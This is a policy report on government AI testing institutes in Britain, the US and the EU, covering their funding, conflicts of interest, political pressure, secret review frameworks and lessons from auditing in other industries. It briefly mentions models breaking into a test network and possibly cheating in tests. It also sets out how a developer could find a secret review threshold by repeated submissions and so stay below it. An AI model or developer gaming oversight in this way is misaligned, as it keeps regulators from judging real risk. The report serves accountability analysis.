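| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2026, UK AI Security Institute) | – | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (2026, Agence Europe) |
| Pay limit | £145,000, about $195,000, below senior leaders (May 2026, The Star) | – | – |
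| Computing | Priority access to public facilities worth over £1.5 billion (2026, UK AI Security Institute) | – | – |

The American and European figures are less complete than the British ones. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. That is roughly right, but UK AISI's budget also pays for research on making AI safer and more than £15 million in grants to outsiders, while the American centre can borrow experts from other agencies. The gap in testing resources alone is therefore probably smaller than eight to one.

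The EU office has the strongest legal powers of the three but may have the most trouble using them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* says the office has well over 100 responsibilities, and reports that two early rounds of hiring produced 27 technology specialists. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. Lawfare adds that few outside evaluators are qualified to test frontier models, so the office can't easily make up for the staff shortage by appointing outside experts. Nair reports that the office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff in September 2026, though some of those posts were for lawyers and operations staff.

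Developers can spend far more than a government institute. Many of UK AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join, according to The Star. Even a package of $2 million a year would be about ten times the institute's pay limit for ordinary staff. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised one new British laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is three times UK AISI's yearly budget, although credits cost a company less to supply than their listed price.

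### The cost of one evaluation

Zero Energy allows a rough estimate of what one thorough evaluation costs. If ten people, each on £145,000 a year, worked on it for the five months it took to build, their pay would come to about £600,000. Running the finished test on GPT-6.2 Astra 100 times, at the median cost of $168 a run, would add only about £12,500. Although the team size is a guess and the estimate leaves out offices, contractors and the time it takes to read the records, building a hard test almost certainly costs far more than running it.

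On these assumptions, an agency that built two such tests a year in each of four areas of danger would spend about £4.8 million ($6.5 million). That is 7% of UK AISI's budget and 65% of CAISI's.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, on a budget of $10 million a year for three fiscal years. Even if it had spent all of that money on evaluations, they would have cost less than $750,000 each on average, so most of them probably reused existing tests, addressed narrower questions or relied on staff paid by other agencies.

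### The contractor's test: Scale AI and DualChem

An agency that can't afford to build its own tests can work with a private firm. CAISSI has done so with Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and testing services to AI developers and governments. Scale published DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark, on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

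DualChem has 600 questions about dual-use chemistry, meaning knowledge that people can use for good or harm, such as a method that may synthesise both a useful substance and a dangerous one. Scale had experts prepare the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge review them, then tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds of the time. The models often recognised that a question might be dual-use and answered it anyway. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

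This is useful information about safeguards but weak evidence of how much a model would help an attacker. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. A novice may not know which questions to ask, or may fail in the laboratory even with a correct answer. Only a human uplift study would directly measure how much a novice gains.

The government and Scale share control of the test. The government chose chemistry, and Sehwag worked alongside CAISSI. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the government has to analyse the findings and make any policy decisions. But Scale organised the writing of the questions and tested the models, and Fenkell offered to repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about. An agency that accepted would have more tests, but might never have staff who could write a test or recognise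 a bad one.

The original agreement also gave developers considerable control. Scale AI's February 2025 announcement said that developers could test their models with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government, so a company could withhold an embarrassing result. Scale argued that it would be costly and slow for the government to build its own testing facilities. The estimate above suggests that this is true for an agency with $10 million, but Scale also had a commercial interest in the argument, since those facilities would compete with its product.

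Scale's business ties raise a further difficulty. It grew by preparing training data for developers, and its customers have included OpenAI and Google. In June 2025, four months after the agreement, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. There is no sign that Meta influenced DualChem. But the test's value depends on its questions staying secret, and Scale, which holds them, has one developer as its largest outside investor and has sold training data to others. A similar overlap caused the trouble over FrontierMath.

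Scale's partnership with CAISSI is a cooperative research and development agreement, under which an American federal laboratory may contribute staff and facilities but not money. Scale therefore presumably covered its own costs, and CAISSI received a test it might not have been able to buy. If Scale lost interest, CAISSI would have to find the money for the next test.

CAISSI could protect itself fairly cheaply by writing some questions that Scale never sees. With 100 questions as difficult as Scale's 600, it could detect a gap of more than about 11 percentage points between a model's scores on the two sets. It would still need to hire a few chemists who could write good questions.

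### Former colleagues and future employers

UK AISI's leaders include several people who previously worked at the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the Prime Minister, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

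Their experience makes the institute better at its job, and its results offer little evidence that it goes easy on former colleagues. It published the unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra and, according to The Star, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Readers can't tell whether friendship influenced a milder conclusion elsewhere, but the same is true of testers from universities.

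Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when they come from a tester's next job than from the last one, because the next job is not yet on the tester's CV. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the American centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and The Star used the same phrase for service at UK AISI. When a tour ends, the obvious employers are the handful of companies whose models the tester has been examining. That prospect can affect a borderline judgement even if no company has made an offer.

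Governments often impose a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not join a company they dealt with. This would be expensive for the people an agency most wants to hire. Suppose a researcher who could earn $2 million a year at a developer takes a government job at $195,000 instead. Over two years, she gives up about $3.6 million. If she then has to wait another year, even with the government still paying her salary, the total rises to about $5.4 million. Some good candidates would turn down the job, and those who still accepted might be the ones with the weakest prospects in industry.

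A narrower rule would bar her only from joining developers whose models she had tested in the past year. But UK AISI tests all the leading companies, so the rule would give her little more choice of employer unless the institute assigned each researcher to one or two companies. That would make it harder to compare models and to reassign staff when a new model arrived. It might still be the better option, particularly for senior staff who sign off the conclusions.

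A recent British case concerned an adviser rather than a tester. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a job at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, described the new job as a global lobbying role and the arrangement as "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government would ever decide that a conflict was too serious to manage through recusal (stepping aside from particular decisions).

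Recusal works well for junior specialists. If one biologist used to work at Google DeepMind, a colleague can test its models instead. Recusal works badly for a director, because staff know what the director thinks even if the director takes no part in the decision. It also works badly in a small team. The EU's safety unit has about 40 people, and might have only one or two who understand a particular technique. Strict recusal could then send the work to someone less able, who could miss enough problems to outweigh the gain in impartiality.

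### Shares and friendships

Shares are easier to handle than job prospects because an agency can require staff to declare and sell them. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded and chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. He has called the choice expensive. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, was heading for a valuation of about $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 at the first valuation would have been worth about $22.5 million at the second, before dilution from new shares.

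Few engineers would accept a loss like that for a government salary. Many will also have private-company shares that they can't sell freely or will receive only after some years. An agency could let them join at once but keep them away from that company's models until they had sold their shares. The agency would lose some of their most valuable knowledge in the meantime, though they could still work on rival models.

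No rule can require government testers to give up their friends at AI companies. UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who have worked in the same laboratories and attended the same conferences may share assumptions about which risks matter, and may be reluctant to embarrass each other. An agency can reduce this effect by hiring from intelligence, public health and universities as well as from AI developers, and by having someone without these ties read the evidence before the conclusions are final. UK AISI's practice of fixing its scoring rules before a model arrives also helps, because testers have less to decide once they know whose model has done badly.

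Higher pay would widen the choice of recruits and make the other rules easier to accept. Raising the pay of 20 specialists from £145,000 to £500,000 would cost about £7.1 million a year, or 11% of UK AISI's budget. Giving 20 American testers the same rise would take nearly all of CAISI's $10 million. Developers could still outbid both agencies, so the extra money would mainly attract people who already prefer public work but can't afford the current pay cut. Other civil servants would reasonably ask why their own pay is capped so much lower.

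### Company credits, joint funding and lobbying

The £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic will go to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The lab does not test the companies' models, and the money is separate from UK AISI's. But the credits are worth up to twice the £100 million the government is putting into the lab, and HM Treasury presented them as a vote of confidence in British expertise. A minister who wanted the lab to succeed would have a reason to stay on good terms with both companies, including when UK AISI was about to publish something damaging about one of them.

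The government could weaken this connection by having the companies commit the full amount in advance, under a contract that does not let them withdraw it. It could also plan the lab's essential work around what the lab could afford without the companies' money, but the lab would then have to do less or receive more public money.

UK AISI's Alignment Project uses joint funding to pay for research into making AI systems behave as intended. The fund had reached £27 million by February 2026, when new partners joined, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Greenberg reports that the project brings together governments, industry, philanthropists and venture capital. Grants for outside research give companies less influence than payments for testing would, because the institute could continue its evaluations if every partner left. Company money would be a more serious problem if it paid the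 researchers who examine the partners' models.

Companies also lobby for their testers to receive more public money. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support, according to the Associated Press. The British industry body techUK recounts in its *Budget Bytes* that it asked for more money for UK AISI before the autumn Budget and welcomed the extra £120 million as a win. The group values the institute as a source of expertise and British influence.

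The companies' support may be sincere, since a competent government tester finds flaws in their products at public expense and reassures customers. They may also prefer a tester without a regulator's powers to the stricter body that might replace it. Neither motive gives them control of the budget, and their support appears to have limited effect, since CAISSI's allocation had not changed by the end of November.

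The risk is that an agency comes to need such support. CAISI, which had no permanent director that autumn, has to persuade Congress to fund it every year, and a company that praises it to lawmakers one year could stay silent the next. UK AISI is better protected because it has what it describes as long-term resourcing commitments. A fixed sum for five years would give CAISI similar security, and a compulsory fee on developers, like those some other industries pay, might do the same. But Congress would have to give up some of its yearly control over spending, and five years at $10 million would protect the centre's independence without funding much testing.

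## Can a government tester be independent of its own government?

A guaranteed budget would not stop ministers or presidents from telling a tester what to examine and what to keep quiet. They may have reason to protect a developer, because governments also buy AI, promote it abroad and want allies who have it.

The American government is one of the developers' customers. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management all use xAI's chatbot Grok to varying degrees. On 5 June 2026 President Trump also directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government that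 buys models has a reason to test them well, because it wants to know their faults. It has less reason to publish the results, since bad ones would embarrass the officials who chose the models.

CAISI's written mandate includes promoting American AI. Besides resisting foreign regulation, its tasks since June 2025 include ensuring "US dominance of international AI standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, contrasts this with the centre's earlier mission of working with academia and civil society as well as industry. She adds that the tension existed from the start, because the centre's parent, NIST, is part of the Commerce Department.

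Political influence can also make findings harsher. Shortly before Claude Mythos Preview came out, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic sued. In the earlier example, the good test produced 16 warnings, all correct. If officials also labelled four harmless models hazardous because they disliked the developers, 4 of the 20 warnings would be false, and readers could not tell which.

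### CAISSI in 2026

In April the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. According to a report by the news site The Information, carried by CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre at about the same time: Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

The next director was apparently Chris Fall, whom News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* quotes in that role in May. The Associated Press reports that the fired director's successor resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

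By 9 June Cairncross had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on advanced models. Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, says Cairncross's reason was national security. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes a pause until the administration had carried out an executive order of 2 June. But the centre was still not publishing in November, three months after the administration had completed the order's testing framework. The Standing also says the centre had published more than 40 evaluations, but NIST gave that number for completed evaluations, so the public had probably seen fewer.

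The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but at least one senator, Ted Budd, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about it on 26 June, in a letter on the U.S. Senate's website, *CAISI Letter* (2026).

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The two stories may describe the same change. If the arrangement is informal, outsiders will find it hard to trace an instruction, because nobody has to record who gave it.

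The new chain of command soon changed when the White House dismissed Cairncross on 19 November and replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to IT Brew's *Changes in the White House and throughout the sector*.

### Influence or interference

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House would politicise the centre's work and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others expected the centre's closeness to the President to bring it prominence and perhaps money.

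The second view has some merit. A warning does little good if nobody powerful reads it, and UK AISI also sent its Zero Energy findings to the Prime Minister before publishing them. A president who took an interest could press a reluctant company to supply its model. But so far there is little sign of either benefit. The centre's budget had not risen by the end of November, and all five major American developers had signed testing agreements before the reported move.

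There is no public evidence that an official has changed any of the centre's findings. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders cannot see the reports and so could not tell if one had been softened. The halt itself is stronger support for the critics, because it keeps unfavourable findings from the public, whatever the reason for it.

The centre's director could brief the President every week and still decide what the centre concludes and publishes. How often a model broke into a test network does not depend on who is in office. Elected leaders should still decide what to do about a dangerous model, including whether its benefits justify the risk.

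### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after models such as Claude Mythos Preview had proved able to find many serious software weaknesses. Testing under the order is voluntary. Tom's Hardware reported that an early, unsigned draft would have made it compulsory.

The order gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities. The agencies included the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks; and NIST. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), a developer can then ask the government whether a model still in development reaches the benchmark's threshold. The NSA director decides after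 consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA, the President's science adviser and others. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

The developer may then give federal testers access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar model. Participating developers may choose the partners together with the government.

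The 30 days are a maximum, down from 90 in an earlier draft. A developer can release its model before the testers have finished, or never submit it, because the order gives the government no veto and expressly creates no licensing requirement.

Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that participation could become almost mandatory in practice, since a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about the choice of partners. He told The Register that the government's role could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Officials could, for example, object to every partner that a disfavoured company proposed and quickly approve a favoured company's preferred customers. Both companies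 would then have a reason to stay on good terms with the people testing their models.

The order also leaves large gaps. Its threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model exceptionally good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order provides no new money and does not define "covered model", and that 30 days may be too short to find some risks.

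CAISSI has a modest role in the process. Its 2025 instructions put it in charge of unclassified evaluations, but the order's benchmark is classified and the NSA makes the final decision. CISA is poorly placed to challenge that decision. The Brennan Center found that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. In November the President nominated Michael LoSapio, head of information security at the data company Palantir, to lead the agency. He appears never to have worked in government, according to TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*.

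### The unpublished framework

The administration says it met the August deadline, but the public has not seen the framework. Early that month, an official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry partners, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the large companies had read it, while open-source developers had mostly missed the preview.

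The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September, as it recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon produced 132 pages but had blacked out almost everything of interest, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

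Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the arrangement and the terms of a related clearinghouse for information on software weaknesses. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government's index of these records includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The framework was still secret in early November.

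The government relied on exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications. The exemption for internal communications seems to fit a draft better than a final text that companies have read. But a court could still accept the classification, and then the public may not see the framework unless the administration decides to release it.

### What secrecy protects

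Some secrecy is necessary to prevent attackers from learning from the benchmark's tasks and to keep the tasks out of training data. There is also a case for hiding the threshold, because a developer could otherwise keep a model's score just below it and avoid the review.

But the threshold is harder to hide from developers, who have the strongest reason to game it, than from the public. Suppose the threshold is on a 100-point scale, and a developer has versions of a model at every level of ability. Each time the developer submits a version, it learns whether the threshold is above or below that version's score. It could start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, locating the threshold to within a point in seven submissions, since 2⁷ is 128. Real versions would not be so evenly spaced, and the NSA could limit the number of requests, but developers could still learn more about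 the threshold than the public could.

The main problem with secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes. Readers of UK AISI's Zero Energy results can allow for the misconfigured router because the institute disclosed it. If the NSA's testers made a similar mistake, or a model cheated in their tests, independent researchers would have no way to notice. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that a check of the final answer can miss a huge mistake in the steps leading to it. Researchers can make that kind of criticism only if they can see how a test works.

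Much of the framework could probably be public without helping an attacker. That includes who may take part, which agency decides, how a developer can appeal and whether a company may remove anything from a report. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would also make favouritism easier to detect.

Government testers sometimes need to delay publishing their results. If a model finds a flaw in hospital software, the testers should keep quiet until the supplier has repaired it. Security researchers commonly give a supplier about 90 days before they publish, and a government tester could adopt a similar limit. Officials would then have to justify each further delay instead of postponing publication indefinitely.

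Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. She was arguing her client's side, and nobody has shown that the framework has led to corruption. Her point about mistakes is stronger because it holds even if every official is honest.

### Research centres as assessors

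The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The group proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres as assessors, which could check the NSA's work without making it public. The government pays for these centres, but universities and non-profit organisations usually run them. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

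A centre would examine the evidence on a model, and officials with security clearance would make the final decision. The federal government already approves cloud services in a similar way. The centres have the secure facilities and technical staff for the work, and their contracts restrict what they may do for anyone else, so they do not depend on developers' money. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources. The step would also have to fit into a testing period of at most 30 days.

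The arrangement would give the centres good protection from developers but little from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the centres would be checking part of the department that sponsors them. The department also uses frontier models and has been in court against Anthropic. The federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and they do help with speed and security clearances. But a centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract, just as a private tester might worry about losing access to a company's next model.

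The proposal would therefore work better against honest mistakes than against political pressure. Scientists outside the chain of command could tell the NSA in writing that its benchmark was too easy, which would leave a record. But if the NSA ignored them, they could not tell the public, because the work is classified.

Congress could strengthen the plan by requiring the centres to send their assessments directly to its intelligence committees. It could also use centres with a different sponsor, such as the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories, which have the same legal form and long experience of secret work. Their budget would still come from the same government, but not from the NSA's parent department.

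The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. This smaller change may be more useful against favouritism, because a company that met the criteria and was still turned away could show that the decision didn't follow them.

### UK AISI inside its ministry

UK AISI is part of the science and technology ministry, so it answers to ministers who also want AI companies to invest in Britain. The credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in October are one example of what the government hopes to gain. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister on AI. This means the institute's findings can reach the top of government, but it also brings a senior tester close to the politics of dealing with the companies.

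The institute has nevertheless been more open than its American counterpart. It published its damaging findings about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, only weeks before the government announced the credits. Even if ministers wanted to protect OpenAI during the negotiations, they did not stop that report. But this evidence is incomplete, because the institute publishes only some of its results and readers do not know who chooses them.

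Britain also has to consider its alliance with the United States, which may be why ministers said so little about the White House request over UK access. The institute's director said more in his letter to Parliament about Mythos 5.1, which Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

This openness rests on custom, and the institute still has no statute of its own. A minister could tell it to stop publishing, much as Cairncross reportedly told the American centre to do. That would attract criticism in Parliament but would not require a new law.

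### Protections that other public bodies have

One way governments limit their own control over bodies that may embarrass them is to give the head a long fixed term. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending, serves a single ten-year term, and the monarch can dismiss them only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it. A fixed term gives little protection without such a limit on dismissal. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but President Trump fired the incumbent in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures.

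A legal duty to publish protects the findings even if the director is weak. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility must produce economic forecasts at least twice a year and lay its reports before Parliament, even when they are awkward for the Chancellor. An AI tester could have a similar duty to publish a summary of each evaluation within a set time of the model's release.

American departments also have inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct and report to Congress as well as to the head of the department. The Commerce Department's inspector general can look into CAISI. The White House has no inspector general, so if the centre's leaders moved there, this check on them would be weaker. Inspectors general are not secure in their own jobs, though. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

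The AI testers have few of these protections.

| Protection | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law making it a separate body | No | No | No, it is part of the European Commission |
| A fixed term for its head, set by law | No | No | No |
| A legal duty to publish test results | No | No | No |
| Questions from elected members | Parliament | Congress | European Parliament |
| Outside audit or inspection | National Audit Office | Commerce Department's inspector general | European Court of Auditors |

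The checks that government testers do have mostly work after the event. An auditor may discover a year later that a minister suppressed a report, when the model has already been on sale for months. A committee can ask about a missing evaluation only if it knows that the evaluation took place. A public list of the models under test, without any results, would give committees that information with little effort, although developers might object to revealing their release plans.

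British spending rules offer a model for cases in which a government has a good reason to intervene. If a department's top civil servant thinks a minister's spending plan is improper or wasteful, he or she can ask for a written instruction. The civil servant must then carry it out, but the instruction goes to the Comptroller and Auditor General, and the government normally publishes it. A testing agency could have the same right. A minister could still block a report for national security reasons, but would have to sign an order that a parliamentary committee could read, in private if necessary. Having to sign might deter a minister who only wanted to do a company a favour.

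Such a rule would be easier to adopt in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually pass the laws it wants. In the United States, Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and can then ask CAISI more questions. To pass a law requiring the centre to publish its findings, they would need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

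## What happened when other industries separated testers from makers?

Governments have long had to decide who should check factories, bonds, banks, medicines and aircraft. In several of these industries, the arrangement changed at a known date or differed between otherwise similar firms, so researchers could measure how much it mattered who did the checking, but nobody has comparable evidence for AI.

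### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants, auditors and officials all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

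The researchers and the board ran an experiment on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
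- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants kept the dust and soot in their boiler chimneys within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked odd.

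The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement was not due to better auditors joining the scheme. Some cheating continued, though. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' dust and soot readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

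Plants also responded by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to have their electricity cut off. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

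The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the pay change mattered. The old system already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. These rules failed, probably because the plant still picked the next auditor and hardly anyone checked the readings.

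Gujarat made the random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks each plant's auditor, so neither auditors nor officials have any say in the choice. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

The re-checks are probably the easiest part to copy for AI. Running a hard test costs far less than building it, so a second team could repeat a sample of another tester's runs. This would catch invented results and careless mistakes. It would not catch a badly designed test, so the second team would also need time to try its own methods.

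### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company or government is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the organisation being assessed chooses and pays its assessor.

The four-year gap let researchers compare how the two agencies rated the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

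A stronger economy would not explain this, since it should have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P became more generous only towards bonds that probably earned it larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating, as you would expect if it was trying to please its most valuable customers.

But companies may also tell an agency more once they are paying it. *The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties* studies the same change and finds that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher company profits later, which suggests that many of the higher ratings were deserved.

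Both accounts could be partly true, since an agency can learn more about its customers and still judge the most valuable ones too favorably. AI testers that depend on voluntary access have a similar reason to stay friendly with developers. A legal right to the information would largely remove that reason.

The conflict of interest was more dangerous in the market for mortgage securities, which are bonds backed by large numbers of home loans, because a few banks issued many of them and could take their business to another rating agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had given the top rating in 2006. The commission called the rating agencies key enablers of the financial crisis.

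CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) notes that many observers count the practice of charging issuers for ratings among the causes of the financial crisis. It can't have been the only cause, since the agencies had been charging issuers for more than 30 years. Their models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. But lack of skill doesn't explain everything. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which an internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

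A private AI evaluator would be in much the same position as an agency rating mortgage securities. There are only five major American developers, so losing one as a client could cost it a fifth of its income or more. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment because it dislikes the result, but the issuer can still go to another agency next time.

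### Bank examiners who take turns

Bank supervisors are public officials, so a bank cannot hire a more lenient one for its next examination. But supervisors do not all apply the same rules the same way.

A state-chartered bank in the United States has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After a 1994 law, the two began taking turns examining healthy banks, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Since the schedule determines whose turn it is, neither supervisor should systematically examine a bank when it is in worse condition.

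In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this schedule to compare federal and state examiners' ratings of the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. At banks where the Federal Reserve was the federal supervisor, it made 73% of the downgrades. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so a bank's rating tended to worsen after a federal examination and partly recover after the next state one.

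On average, switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's own ratings. The difference was largest for management quality, which depends more on the examiner's judgement than measures such as capital do.

Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervision. Some of these changes began before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for a stricter examination. If so, the difference in ratings probably understates how much stricter the federal examiners were.

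State supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and when they had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that corruption or the hope of a job at a bank explained the leniency. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, but a weak local economy could have caused both the leniency and the failures. Banks whose state and federal ratings differed more were also more likely to fail later, which is better evidence that the stricter examiners had found real problems.

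A government AI tester could likewise become lenient because its country's economy depends on developers, or because it is short of money and skilled staff.

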